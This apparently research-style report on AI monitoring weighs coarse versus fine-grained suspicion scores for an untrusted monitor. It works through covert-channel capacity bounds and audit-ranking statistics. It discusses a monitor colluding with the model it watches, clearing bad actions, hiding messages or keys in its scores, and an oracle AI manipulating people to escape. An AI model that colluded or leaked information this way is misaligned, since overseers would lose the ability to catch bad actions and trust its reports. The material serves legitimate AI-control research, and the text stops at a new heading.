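# How finely an AI monitor should score suspicion: audit ranking against hidden communication

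## What a monitor reports and why its answers might be kept short

An AI monitor is an AI system that reads the actions of another AI system, the monitored model, and reports how suspicious each one looks. The monitored model may be writing software, sorting email or operating a computer for someone, and it takes far more actions than any staff could check. The monitor therefore scores every action, and people closely examine the few with the most suspicious scores. Whoever designs such an arrangement has to decide whether the monitor should answer yes or no or give a numerical score, and how fine-grained that score should be.

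Suppose the monitored model performs 10,000 actions a day, 20 of them are bad (such as leaking a confidential document or planting a flaw in a program), and people have time for 200 audits. The figures are invented, but the proportions matter: one action in 500 is bad, and people can audit one in 50. If auditors chose their 200 at random, they would find a bad action about once every two and a half days. The number they catch therefore depends mostly on which 200 actions the monitor selects for them.

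A few terms describe such a day's work.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion score | A number the monitor gives an action, higher meaning more suspicious | The deletion of a log file gets a 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 |
| Level | One of the distinct values a score may take | A scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10 has 11 levels |
| Verdict | A yes-or-no answer, that is, a score with two levels | "Suspicious: yes" |
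| Threshold | The score at or above which an action gets a flag | With a threshold of 7, the deletion gets a flag |
| Tie | Two or more actions with the same score, which the score cannot put in order | 600 actions all score 7 |
| Audit budget | The number or share of actions that people can examine closely | 200 a day, or 2% |
| Catch rate | The share of bad actions that end up in the audit | The auditors reach 15 of the 20 bad actions: 75% |
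| False-positive rate | The share of harmless actions that get a flag | 499 of the 9,980 harmless actions: 5% |
| Covert channel | A path by which information passes although nobody meant it for communication | One program slows the computer down, and another program notices |
| Bit | The information in a yes or no when both answers are equally likely | One verdict carries at most one bit |

A false-positive rate of 5% means 499 false alarms a day. If the monitor also flagged all 20 bad actions, the auditors would face 519 flags with time to check only 200, and a bare verdict would not help them choose which to check. A finer score would help, provided the monitor can tell the worse cases from the milder ones. The case for short answers starts with doubts about the monitor itself.

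### Why a capable monitor may be untrusted

A monitor needs to be nearly as skilled as the model that wrote a piece of code to notice that the code does something it should not. The most skilled monitor available is often a second copy of the monitored model or a close relative, so overseers who have doubts about the model have the same doubts about its monitor. Such a monitor is called untrusted because overseers lack assurance that it won't cooperate with the monitored model against them. The term does not imply that it has done so.

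Testing the monitor beforehand helps less than one would hope. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that an evaluator who sees only behaviour cannot distinguish a weak model from a stronger one that imitates it exactly. Imitation works only in this direction, because a model can ignore a distinction it detects but cannot act on one it misses. The proof covers only exact imitation, so an imperfect imitation could still be detected. But when a monitor does not flag a bad action in a test, its overseers cannot tell from the miss alone whether it failed to see the problem or failed to report it.

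Such cooperation is a form of collusion, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. The survey notes that several approaches to safety, including using AI to help supervise other AI, rely on the systems not cooperating. Its best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which began widely adopting adaptive price-setting software in 2017. Margins in duopolies rose by 28% with its adoption. Pricing software is very different from a language model that reviews code, so the case proves little about monitors, but it does support the survey's warning that systems can learn to collude without any developer intending it. The survey adds that two systems can coordinate without communicating, because a common cause shapes both. Shared training would be an obvious candidate.

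A colluding monitor could score the monitored model's bad actions low, or it could hide a message in its scores by letting them depend on something besides suspicion. A reader who knew what to look for would then learn something the overseers never meant to pass on. Short answers help only against hidden messages, because a lenient monitor can protect the model just as well with a false "no" as with a false 2 out of 10.

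Researchers have also observed leniency in present systems, where it occurs without any deliberate scheme. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to rate actions for risk or correctness from 0 to 10, or to approve or reject them. The same action appeared either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier output. Models judged it more leniently when it appeared as their own. In one setting they became five times as likely to approve a code patch written under the influence of a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions planted in the material a model reads. In a simulated leak of confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a disclosure 9 or 10 for risk in a fresh context and 0 when it appeared as the model's own act. Ratings also became worse at separating patches that passed their tests from patches that failed.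 On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, they fell from 0.99 to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply.

Khullar and colleagues doubt that this bias has the same causes as deliberate collusion. Surprisingly, it nearly vanished when the prompt told the model that it had written the action. The effect appeared in approvals as well as in 11-level scores, so using fewer levels would not have removed it.

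### From Lampson's bill to the yes-or-no oracle

The idea of limiting what a program can pass on through its answers is more than fifty years old. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program that belongs to somebody else. The service's owner must get a copy of the bill, and Lampson worried that the service could encode the customer's data in it. Unlike incorrect results, such a leak generally gives the customer no sign that anything went wrong.

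His mildest remedy was to restrict the form of the bill, which he thought would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". Eliminating the leak required a rule he called masking, under which the customer works out the bill from published prices and the service may only accept or refuse the job, much as firms do with purchase orders. He also required a confined program to keep no memory between calls. Where full enforcement was impractical, the customer could accept some leakage and put a bound on it.

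Lampson called the bill a "legitimate" channel, because it exists to carry information, and reserved "covert" for side effects such as the load a program puts on the computer. Later writers often call the hidden use of a bill covert too, and a suspicion score is similar, because it is a permitted message that can carry a hidden one. The distinction mattered in practice. According to a Purdue University lecture, Steven Lipner argued in a 1975 comment on Lampson's note that designers could close the legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but would lose more by closing the covert ones.

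That reassurance does not apply to monitors. A customer can compute a bill from a price list, but nobody can compute the right suspicion score without redoing the monitor's work. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives Lampson's customer the same problem by supposing that she can check only whether the bill is roughly plausible. She can then no longer use masking and can only put an upper limit on the leak, which is the capacity of each bill (the most information it could carry) multiplied by the number of bills.

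Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, defined a confinement problem for AI and proposed a protocol for a more secure enclosure, which he hoped might delay the harms of a superintelligent system while people benefited from it. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined the oracle, an AI that only answers questions. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) lists some of the controls that people had suggested for oracles. One was to allow only yes-or-no answers. Another, which resembles Lampson's ban on memory, was to reset the oracle after every question so that it could not manipulate its user over a long series of replies.

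*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) contains the fullest treatment of short answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that an oracle of unlimited intelligence wants to escape, and that at least one possible output would bring about its escape, by trickery, bribery, blackmail or some subtler route. They proposed two designs. The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer and an automatic system marks it instead, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. The low-bandwidth oracle may choose only from a list of answers that its makers believe to be safe. The list can be as short as "yes" and "no", and Armstrong and O'Rourke thought it highly unlikely that either word would persuade anyone to release the oracle. For longer answers, they suggested estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and keeping answers shorter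 than that.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also identified a way the scheme could fail. Suppose messages of up to 5 bits are safe, and a question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. Asking two oracles for 5 bits each can be unsafe, because if nobody can verify one half until the other arrives, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. A single oracle that optimizes its rewards over many questions poses the same threat. To prevent this, they proposed rewarding each answer on its own and settling that reward before asking for the next answer.

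A monitor fails that condition on an ordinary working day, when it gives 10,000 answers and people can check only 200 of them. Even if a single verdict is safe, that doesn't establish that thousands of mostly unchecked verdicts are.

The two settings also differ in who might receive the message. An oracle's designers worried about its human reader, who is hard to manipulate with one word. With an untrusted monitor, the worry is that the reader is another AI, perhaps a copy with the same training, which might find extra meaning in an answer where a person would not. Schroeder de Witt argues that this makes a small number of bits less reassuring. If the sender and receiver have enough in common that both can tell which fact is most worth passing on, the message has to carry only that fact's value. For example, one bit can convey whether a person is likely to default on a loan, and leaking it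 may do more damage than leaking pages of the rest of their file.

On this view, limiting leaked information limits harm only if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender is not acting strategically, the parties lack the common ground to settle on a damaging fact, or the remaining capacity is too small to convey that fact. When the harm is spread over a long record, ordinary restrictions usually meet the last condition, and Lampson's reasoning holds. The argument concerns worst cases and does not estimate how often real models could meet them. Still, it is enough to show that a one-bit answer cannot be assumed safe just because it is short.

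### Two paths for information

Information travels through a monitoring system in two stretches, and a limit on levels acts on only one of them.

The monitored model passes information to the monitor through its actions. A program of several hundred lines can hold far more information than any score, and the monitor has to read all of it to do its job, whether it then answers on two levels or a hundred. The monitor's own discernment limits how much it takes in. Mahran shows that a monitor's flag can vary only with differences the monitor picks up, so two actions that look identical to it must get the same answer. (Some monitors include a random element, which Mahran counts as part of the input.) A finer scale therefore cannot create distinctions. If a monitor can tell apart only five grades of suspicion, a hundred-level scale tells the auditors nothing more, but it leaves a colluding monitor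 much more room for hidden messages.

A monitor passes information to its readers through its answer, and the number of score levels limits how much each answer can carry. This limit holds only if the monitor outputs nothing but the score. Adding a paragraph of explanation to a yes-or-no verdict would remove it. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs AI agents, acknowledges that designers cannot remove every covert channel. It narrows those that remain with fixed answer fields, standard output sizes and limits on how often an agent may send anything, to keep the leak small enough to model and watch.

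### Where the disagreement lies

Auditors who can review only 200 of 10,000 actions want the monitor to rank them all. Using fewer score levels creates more ties in that ranking, but it also leaves an untrusted monitor less room to hide a message in its scores. People who weigh these effects against each other can reach one of three conclusions.

Some would keep the answers binary, applying Lampson's restricted bill and the low-bandwidth oracle to monitoring. A major advantage is that the limit on how much each answer can communicate holds even if the monitor is colluding, so nobody has to detect collusion or even decide whether it is likely. But binary answers leave auditors with many tied flags, the bits add up over a day's verdicts, and Schroeder de Witt points out that one well-chosen bit can be enough for collusion.

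Others would keep the scores fine-grained. Tied scores make the audit ranking less useful every day, whether or not the monitor is honest, while hidden messages do harm only if the monitor colludes and someone can use what it sends. The strength of this argument depends on how many levels of suspicion current monitors can reliably tell apart.

The remaining position is that who reads the score matters more than how finely it is graded. Lampson's service could leak through the bill only because the service's owner received a copy. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) made a related point, that developers should handle even "log files and metrics" with great care once a system passes some level of intelligence. A suspicion score is one such metric, and if only a few auditors see it, a message hidden in it reaches no one else, however many levels the score has. But when overseers block an action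 because its score was high, the monitored model may well notice the block and so learn something about the score without seeing it.

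## Information theory: how much a set of possible answers can carry

Overseers can limit how much information a monitor's score carries by limiting the number of possible scores, even when they cannot be sure who will read the score or notice its effects. A monitor that must give one of k answers can distinguish at most k cases for a reader, whatever code they share. A series of b yes-or-no answers, or b bits, has 2^b possible combinations, so an output with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, where log₂ k is the number b for which 2^b equals k.

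Fractions of a bit are easier to understand across several answers. Three scores on a five-level scale have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible combinations, slightly fewer than the 128 combinations of seven two-option verdicts. The three scores therefore carry slightly less than seven bits in total, or about 2.32 bits each. The table applies the formula to four scales and to a day of 10,000 actions.

| Levels | Bits per answer, at most | Bits in 10,000 answers, at most | Answers needed to single out one of a million possibilities |
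|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10,000 | 20 |
| 5 | 2.32 | about 23,200 | 9 |
| 11 | 3.46 | about 34,600 | 6 |
| 101 | 6.66 | about 66,600 | 3 |

The number of bits a score can carry grows much more slowly than its number of levels. A 101-level scale has about 50 times as many levels as a two-level verdict but can carry less than seven times as many bits.

*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (Phan, 2015) proves the bound for computer programs, in steps that work for any output. The proof measures uncertainty by entropy, which is calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible value by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adding up the results and dropping the minus sign. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. The secret is whatever the reader would like to learn, such as the contents of a confidential file that the monitor has read.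 The leak is the reader's uncertainty about the secret before seeing the output, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. This difference equals the entropy of the output minus a quantity that cannot be negative, so the leak cannot exceed the output's entropy. An output with k possible values has a maximum entropy of log₂ k, reached when all k are equally likely. The leak equals log₂ k only if the secret fully determines the output and all k values are equally likely.

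An honest monitor will rarely use its levels equally often, because most actions are harmless. If it flags 519 of 10,000 actions, each verdict carries 0.29 bits on average, or about 2,900 bits a day. If 90% of scores on an 11-level scale are 0 and the rest fall evenly on the other ten levels, each score carries 0.80 bits on average. But a colluding monitor can change how often it uses each level, so these lower figures are limits only if something outside the monitor, such as a fixed quota of flags, enforces the proportions.

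The count of possible answers must also include every difference a reader can observe. Kawamoto and Given-Wilson (2015), in *Quantitative Information Flow for Scheduler-Dependent Systems*, model an output as a sequence of events in which the reader may notice the passage of time. If a yes-or-no verdict can arrive at any of four distinguishable moments, it has eight possible values and can carry 3 bits. Likewise, anyone who sees the probabilities that a language model assigns to "yes" and "no" has a finely graded score, whichever word the model prints.

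A written explanation can carry far more information than a verdict or a score. A paragraph of 100 words, each chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000, could in principle carry about 1,560 bits, as much as 1,560 verdicts or 234 scores on a 101-level scale. Nearly all of those paragraphs would be gibberish, and an auditor would notice. But if grammar and sense left an average of only two acceptable words at each position, the paragraph could still carry 100 bits. The monitor would write one such paragraph for every action.

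### Two measures for a noisy answer

Counting the possible answers assumes that the answer arrives as the monitor sent it. If something outside the monitor's control flips each verdict with 10% probability, the output still has two values but can no longer carry a full bit. How much it can carry depends on the question.

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) extended earlier work on communication to account for noise. Shannon capacity is the average information an output gives about its input when the input probabilities are chosen to make that average as large as possible. For the verdict with a 10% chance of being flipped, the capacity is 1 bit minus the entropy of the flip, which is 0.47 bits, leaving 0.53 bits. Over a long series, a sender with a suitable code could approach this rate, getting nearly 5,300 bits through 10,000 such verdicts with very few errors.

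Someone who sees a single verdict and has to act on it gets no benefit from a long code. For this case, researchers in quantitative information flow, the branch of computer security that measures leaks, use min-capacity. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, gives the formula:

min-capacity = log₂ ( Σ_y max_x p(y|x) )

Here p(y|x) is the probability of output y when the input is x. We take the highest probability each output has under any input, add these probabilities over all outputs, and take the logarithm of the sum. For the flipped verdict, the highest probability is 0.9 for both "yes" and "no", so the sum is 1.8, and log₂ 1.8 is 0.85 bits. A reader guessing the result of a coin toss would be right 50% of the time without the verdict and 90% of the time with it, which is 1.8 times as often.

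Shannon capacity is the number of bits per answer that could get through reliably over a long run, while min-capacity measures how much seeing one answer could improve a single guess. Without noise, both equal log₂ k, because every output in use has an input that is certain to produce it. With noise, min-capacity is at least as large as Shannon capacity, so it is the safer figure if only one is used.

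The difference matters most when a leak is rare but complete. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (Ngo and Huisman, 2013) discusses two programs that handle a secret 64-bit number. One prints the whole number if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise prints 1. The other always prints the last nine bits. By Shannon's measure the first leaks 8.17 bits and the second leaks 9, so the second looks worse. But someone who gets one guess at the secret has more than a one in eight chance of being right after seeing the first program's output, and only a one in 2^55 chance (about one in 36 quadrillion) after seeing the second's. Shannon's measure averages over outcomes, so it can understate the risk of a rare but complete leak, and one such leak is enough to compromise a secret such as an encryption key.

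### What b bits buy a guesser

Suppose a reader has one guess at a secret. If the monitor's answer carries at most b bits, seeing it multiplies the reader's chance of guessing correctly by at most 2^b.

A reader who will see one of k = 2^b possible answers can prepare at most k guesses at the secret, one for each answer. Each guess is right with probability at most p, the chance that the best single guess is right. The reader wins only when the guess prepared for the actual answer is right, so the chance of winning is at most k × p, or 2^b × p. *Fuzzy Extractors*, a paper on making cryptographic keys from fingerprints and other noisy data, proves a more general version of this bound, in which the reader may already have other information about the secret.

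A limit on bits protects long, unpredictable secrets well but gives short facts almost no protection. If the secret is one of a million equally likely numbers, a verdict raises the chance of a correct guess from one in a million to at most two in a million, and a score on 101 levels raises it to at most 101 in a million. But if the secret has only two equally likely values, a single verdict can raise the chance from 50% to certainty. Schroeder de Witt's example of the loan applicant's likely default is close to this case.

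Overseers can use the bound without knowing in advance which secret a monitor might pass on. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) defines "maximal leakage" as the largest factor by which an output can raise the chance of guessing any function of the data behind it, such as a whole file, one name in it or its number of pages. Mestel derives an exact formula for a leak about any secret connected with the input, and it gives the same sum as min-capacity, taken over the outputs that actually occur. An earlier theorem, which Mestel also describes, extends the limit from exact guesses to other kinds of success, such as a partly correct guess or a correct guess within three tries.

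The factor 2^b is an average over the possible answers, and a rare answer can raise the chance of a correct guess by much more. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) describes pointwise maximal leakage, which other researchers had introduced as a variant of maximal leakage. It measures what a single answer reveals instead of the average. An answer can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most one over the answer's own probability. If a monitor flags 519 actions in 10,000, a flag could make a correct guess up to 19 times as likely, while a decision not to flag could raise the chance by only about 5%. *Fuzzy Extractors* shows that such large jumps must be rare, since a verdict can raise the chance more than 200-fold at most one time in a hundred.

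### Adding up a day's answers

Auditors rarely deal with only one answer, so the bounds have to work for a series. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) proves that when two outputs concern separate secrets, their combined min-capacity equals the sum of their individual min-capacities. When both outputs concern the same secret, the combined min-capacity is at most that sum and may be much less.

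Their example of the second case is again a verdict that flips 10% of the time. Two such verdicts about the same coin toss have a joint min-capacity of 0.85 bits, although their separate min-capacities add up to 1.70 bits. A second verdict makes the reader surer when it agrees with the first but leaves even odds when it disagrees, and the overall chance of a correct guess stays at 90%.

Repeated answers can leak information even when a test of single answers would find no leak. Kawamoto and colleagues change the example so that the reader already believes, with 90% confidence, that the secret has one particular value. One verdict then leaks nothing by the one-guess measure, because even a contrary verdict only brings the reader to 50–50, which is no reason to change the guess. Two contrary verdicts justify changing it, so with two verdicts the reader's success rate rises from 90% to 97.2%.

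The sums also require that, once the inputs are fixed, no answer influences the next. Kawamoto and colleagues construct a pair of outputs that reveal nothing separately but one bit together, because the second depends on the first. A monitor that remembers its earlier answers could produce such outputs, a small version of the divided message that worried Armstrong and O'Rourke. Counting the possible combinations still gives a valid upper limit in this case. A series of 10,000 verdicts has 2^10,000 combinations, so it can carry at most 10,000 bits, however the answers depend on one another.

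### Capacity is a worst case

A program can leak far less than its capacity. For example, a password check compares a guess with the password and answers "right" or "wrong", so its capacity is 1 bit. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (Heusser and Malacaria, 2010) points out that if the password is a random string of 64 bits, the answer is almost certain to be "wrong", which rules out only one of 2^64 strings. The average leak is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits. The same program leaks a full bit if the person guessing has good reason to think the guess has a 50% chance of being right, and capacity assumes whichever distribution of secrets leaks the most.

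Adding up the capacities of repeated answers can greatly overstate how much they carry together. Someone who tries 10,000 different passwords can see only 10,001 different results: success on one of the tries, or no success. Those results carry at most 13.3 bits, whereas adding the capacities would allow 10,000. Ngo and Huisman contrast the password check with a program that reports whether the secret is in the upper or lower half of its range. Each program doubles the chance of a correct guess, so both leak 1 bit by the one-guess measure. But 64 answers of the second kind, each halving the range that remains, reveal a 64-bit secret completely. Shannon's measure correctly separates these two programs, although it failed with the earlier pair, and Ngo and Huisman conclude that no single measure is likely to suit every case.

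Mestel proves that this contrast holds for any system with a finite number of internal states and no randomness. The information that can flow through such a system grows either logarithmically, as in the password check, or in proportion to the number of steps. Mestel calls logarithmic growth safe and proportional growth dangerous, and gives an efficient procedure for telling them apart. The procedure needs a full description of the system, which nobody has in a usable form for a language model. A monitor that can pick any level for any action has to count as dangerous, because information can flow through it at log₂ k bits per action.

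Measuring the leak directly would give a smaller and more realistic number. In an example from Kawamoto and colleagues, ten noisy reports on one secret leak 0.13 bits, while the sum of their capacities is 4.11 bits. But they could calculate the leak because they knew the probability of every secret and every report. Estimating it from trials takes a huge number of runs when there are many possible secrets and outputs. An untrusted monitor may also behave differently in trials than it does at work.

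Calculating a capacity requires far less knowledge, which has made it useful in practice. Heusser and Malacaria checked whether a program could produce more than N distinguishable outputs, instead of measuring how much it leaks. Their method detected four known flaws in the Linux kernel, each of which could leak at least 6 bits, and proved that the official patches fixed three of them. The check is even simpler for a monitor, because a few lines of code can reject any answer that isn't on the permitted list, and nobody has to understand how the monitor chose it.

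### One bit is enough to clear a bad action

Limiting a monitor's capacity to send hidden messages does not prevent it from being too lenient, because every scale lets it falsely answer "no". If it answers "no" to all 10,000 actions, its output has zero entropy and carries no hidden message, but the monitor is worthless because auditors must choose their 200 cases at random.

Limiting the monitor's output also does not limit how much information it can receive. A program of 300 lines with 40 characters a line takes up 96,000 bits in ordinary storage, more than a full day of scores on a 101-level scale could carry. Most of that space is needed to make the program work, but a request for leniency would take up very little. If the program's writer and the monitor are copies of the same model, the monitor might be lenient without a request.

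People who favour short answers can accept both points, since short answers are meant to limit what the monitor can tell other systems. A monitor reads everything the monitored model does, including any confidential material the model handles. If that material included a 256-bit encryption key, one written explanation might have room for the whole key, but sending it would take at least 39 scores on a 101-level scale, or 256 verdicts. Overseers can test for leniency by slipping in actions they know to be bad and checking whether the monitor flags them. This test does not work for hidden messages, because the scores that carry a message can all look reasonable, just as Lampson's bill could look normal to the customer who paid it.

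How much protection a two-level scale gives depends on how many answers the receiving system can observe. If it can observe all 10,000 verdicts, they could carry the 256-bit key almost 40 times over, so cutting the scale to two levels does not keep the key safe. If it can observe only 50, the verdicts carry at most 50 bits and leave it with no better than one chance in 2^206 of guessing the key, while 50 scores on a 101-level scale could carry the whole key. In that middle range, the number of levels determines whether the full key can get out. A single verdict is enough to reveal a fact with two possible values.

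Based on the same figures, the 100-word explanation is probably the first thing to cut. Leaving it out reduces the capacity of each answer by a factor of up to 234 and creates no ties, though auditors lose the monitor's reasons for its score. Going from 101 levels to two reduces capacity by a factor of about seven and creates many more ties.

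## Statistics: what ranking loses when scores are grouped into levels

A tie between two actions doesn't matter if auditors will check both or neither. It matters only when the audit budget runs out partway through a tied group, because auditors must then choose within that group without help from the score. The loss from a coarse score therefore depends on where its ties fall in the ranking as well as how many there are.

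### The ROC curve of a score with few levels

A low threshold flags most of the bad actions along with many harmless ones, and a high threshold flags few of either. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one point for each threshold, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the share of bad actions flagged on the vertical axis. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is too high to flag anything, and ends in the top right corner, where everything is flagged. A monitor that guessed at random would produce the diagonal between them.

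A score with k levels has only k − 1 thresholds that give points between the corners of the ROC plot, because a threshold at the lowest level flags everything. A yes-or-no verdict has one such threshold, and a scale from 0 to 10 has ten. *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems* (Sacchetto and Gasparini, 2018) gives an example in which radiological exams sorted 109 patients into five grades, from −− to ++. A more reliable method, such as biopsy, showed that 51 of them had the disease.

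| Grade | Patients without the disease | Patients with the disease | False-positive rate if this grade and all higher ones get a flag | Share of diseased patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ++ | 2 | 33 | 3% | 65% |
| + | 11 | 11 | 22% | 86% |
| +− | 6 | 2 | 33% | 90% |
| − | 6 | 2 | 43% | 94% |
| −− | 33 | 3 | 100% | 100% |

The last row flags every patient, so doctors have four usable thresholds. None gives a false-positive rate of 10%, for example, but doctors can reach that rate by flagging everyone graded ++ and a random 35% of those graded +. This catches 72% of the diseased patients on average.

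Breaking ties at random in this way joins neighbouring points with a straight line. A random third of a tied group contains, on average, a third of its bad cases and a third of its harmless ones. As the fraction grows, both rates rise in proportion, so the point moves in a straight line from one threshold to the next. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, prove that any point on such a line can be reached by tossing a weighted coin for each case. They also explain why a graph should not use whatever order the tied cases happen to be in. The curve would look too good if the bad cases came first and too bad if the harmless ones did. The straight line halves the area between these extremes.

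The slope of each line is a likelihood ratio, as *On the choice of using raw or demographically-corrected scores* (2026) notes. Here, that is the share of bad cases at that level divided by the share of harmless cases at the same level. For the patients, the slope is about 19 at ++, 1.1 at +, 0.4 at both +− and −, and 0.1 at −−. Since +− and − have the same slope, their lines form one longer line, and the doctors could merge the two grades without losing anything.

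If the slope of the ROC curve falls steadily from left to right, the score's levels are in the right order. If the slope rises somewhere, the score has placed weaker evidence above stronger evidence. Sacchetto and Gasparini construct an example with a continuous score from 0 to 3. Harmless cases are spread evenly over the range, while 39% of bad cases score above 2 and 56% score between 1 and 2. Flagging the middle third of the range therefore catches more bad cases than flagging the top third, with the same false-positive rate. A three-level score that ranked the middle third first would beat the continuous score.

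*Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) describes the usual fix for levels in the wrong order, which is to merge neighbouring levels until a higher score never means a lower chance that a case is bad. Merging replaces each dent in the ROC curve with a straight line. If a monitor's 9s turned out to be harmless more often than its 8s, auditors would do better treating both as one level. Using fewer levels can therefore improve a ranking, but only if the original score had some levels in the wrong order.

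### Twenty bad actions and 200 audits

On the example day from the start of the report, the monitored model performed 10,000 actions, 20 of them bad, and people could audit 200. To calculate how many bad actions the audit would catch with each kind of score, suppose the monitor forms a finely graded internal score before it reports anything. Scores for harmless actions are normally distributed with mean 0, and scores for bad actions are normally distributed with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The two distributions overlap considerably, and about one in six bad actions and most harmless actions score below 1.

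The calculation requires only the average numbers of harmless and bad actions that score above a given threshold. For a threshold of 1.0, these are 1,583 harmless actions (15.9% of all harmless actions) and 16.8 bad actions (84.1% of all bad actions).

| Threshold | Harmless actions above it | Bad actions above it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,583 | 16.8 | 1,600 |
| 2.0 | 227 | 10.0 | 237 |
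| 2.07 | 191 | 9.4 | 200 |
| 2.5 | 62 | 6.2 | 68 |
| 3.0 | 13.5 | 3.2 | 16.6 |

Auditors with the full ranking check the top 200 actions, down to a score of about 2.07. On average, they catch 9.4 of the 20 bad actions, or 47%. Auditors who pick 200 of the 10,000 actions at random catch 0.4 on average, or 2%.

Suppose the monitor reports only whether an action's score exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 1.0, it flags 1,600 actions, 16.8 of them bad. The auditors can't rank the flagged actions and can check only one in eight, so they catch 2.1 bad ones. With the threshold at 3.0, they check all 16.6 flagged actions and catch 3.2 bad ones. They use the remaining 183 audits on a random sample of the 9,983 unflagged actions, which include 16.8 bad ones, and catch another 0.3, for a total of 3.5.

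Extra levels help when the number of actions above one of the new thresholds is close to the audit budget, which here is 200. With three levels, divided at 1.0 and 2.5, auditors first check the 68 actions in the top level and catch 6.2 bad ones. Their remaining 132 audits go to the middle level, which has 10.7 bad actions among 1,532, and catch 0.9 more, for a total of 7.1. Adding a threshold at 2.0 splits the middle level. The 132 audits then go to a group of 169 actions, 3.8 of them bad, and catch 3.0, which raises the total to 9.2.

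| What the monitor reports | Bad actions caught in 200 audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random audits) | 0.4 |
| Verdict, threshold 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Verdict, threshold 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Three levels, thresholds 1.0 and 2.5 | 7.1 |
| Four levels, thresholds 1.0, 2.0 and 2.5 | 9.2 |
| Verdict, threshold 2.07 | 9.4 |
| Full ranking | 9.4 |

Even the full ranking misses more than half of the bad actions. No scale can recover that loss, because it comes from the monitor's limited ability to tell bad actions from harmless ones. If the bad actions had a mean score of 3 instead of 2, the full ranking would catch 16.4 of them. In this example, improving the monitor helps far more than adding levels to a two-level scale with a well-placed cutoff.

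### Why a well-placed verdict matches a full ranking

The verdict at 2.07 catches as many bad actions as the full ranking because both select the same 200 actions for audit. The full ranking also orders the actions within the flagged group and among the other 9,800, but auditors who check every flagged action and nothing else don't use that order.

An audit budget appears on the ROC graph as a line. The auditors can afford any combination of rates for which

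9,980 × (false-positive rate) + 20 × (share of bad actions flagged) ≤ 200.

Harmless actions are so numerous that the line is almost vertical, running from a false-positive rate of 2.0% at the bottom of the graph to 1.8% at the top. The auditors do best at the point where the ROC curve crosses this line. Provost and Fawcett describe the same problem in terms of a workforce that can process only K cases, and note that many screening problems in marketing and information retrieval have this constraint. They show that the best available choice lies on the outer boundary of the ROC points and may require choosing at random between two thresholds.

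The match is exact only if the verdict flags exactly 200 actions. With a fixed threshold, the number of flags varies by chance, typically by about 14 a day in this example if the actions are independent. On a day with 214 flags, the auditors have to leave out 14 at random, and on a day with 186, they have 14 audits left over and no guidance on where to use them. On average, this variation reduces the number of bad actions caught by a small fraction of one a day.

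Common summary measures can hide all this. The most popular is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. According to *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019), it equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties settled at random. Grouping lowers the AUC because it replaces parts of the curve with straight lines, which cut off some of the area beneath it. *FROC* (2024), a paper on making classifiers fairer, derives an upper limit on the area lost when k straight pieces replace the curve, as they do for a k-level score. This limit is proportional to 1/k. Reducing the radiological exams' five grades to two would lower the AUC from 0.89 to 0.82 at best.

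Of the two verdicts in the audit example, the one with the higher AUC is less useful for auditing. The full score has an AUC of 0.92, the verdict with a threshold of 1.0 has 0.84, and the verdict with a threshold of 2.07 has 0.73. Yet in 200 audits, the 2.07 verdict catches more than four times as many bad actions as the 1.0 verdict. The 1.0 threshold separates bad actions from the rest better overall, but mostly among actions that nobody has time to check.

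Provost and Fawcett give an example of the same problem in complete rankings. Two programs rank 100 cases, half of them positive. The first puts 20 positive cases at the top and orders the rest at random. The second puts 20 negative cases at the bottom and orders the rest at random. Both have an AUC of 0.70. But someone with time to check 20 cases finds 20 positive ones with the first program and 12.5 on average with the second. The second program is better only for someone who can check more than 50 cases.

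Among real monitors too, the one with the higher AUC can catch less when few false alarms are allowed. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested monitors on simulated committees of language-model agents, some of which were secretly colluding. One monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, trained by a published method. Another was a language model that read the committee's public conversation. The probe had the higher AUC, 0.78 against 0.67. But when only 1% of honest episodes were allowed to raise a false alarm, the probe caught 6% of the attempts at collusion and the language model caught 25%. The language model's figures come from the best of several ways of combining its scores, so they may be somewhat inflated, though probably not enough to explain a fourfold difference. Overseers choosing a monitor or a scale for audits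 should compare catch rates at the audit budget they expect to have.

### What finer scores add

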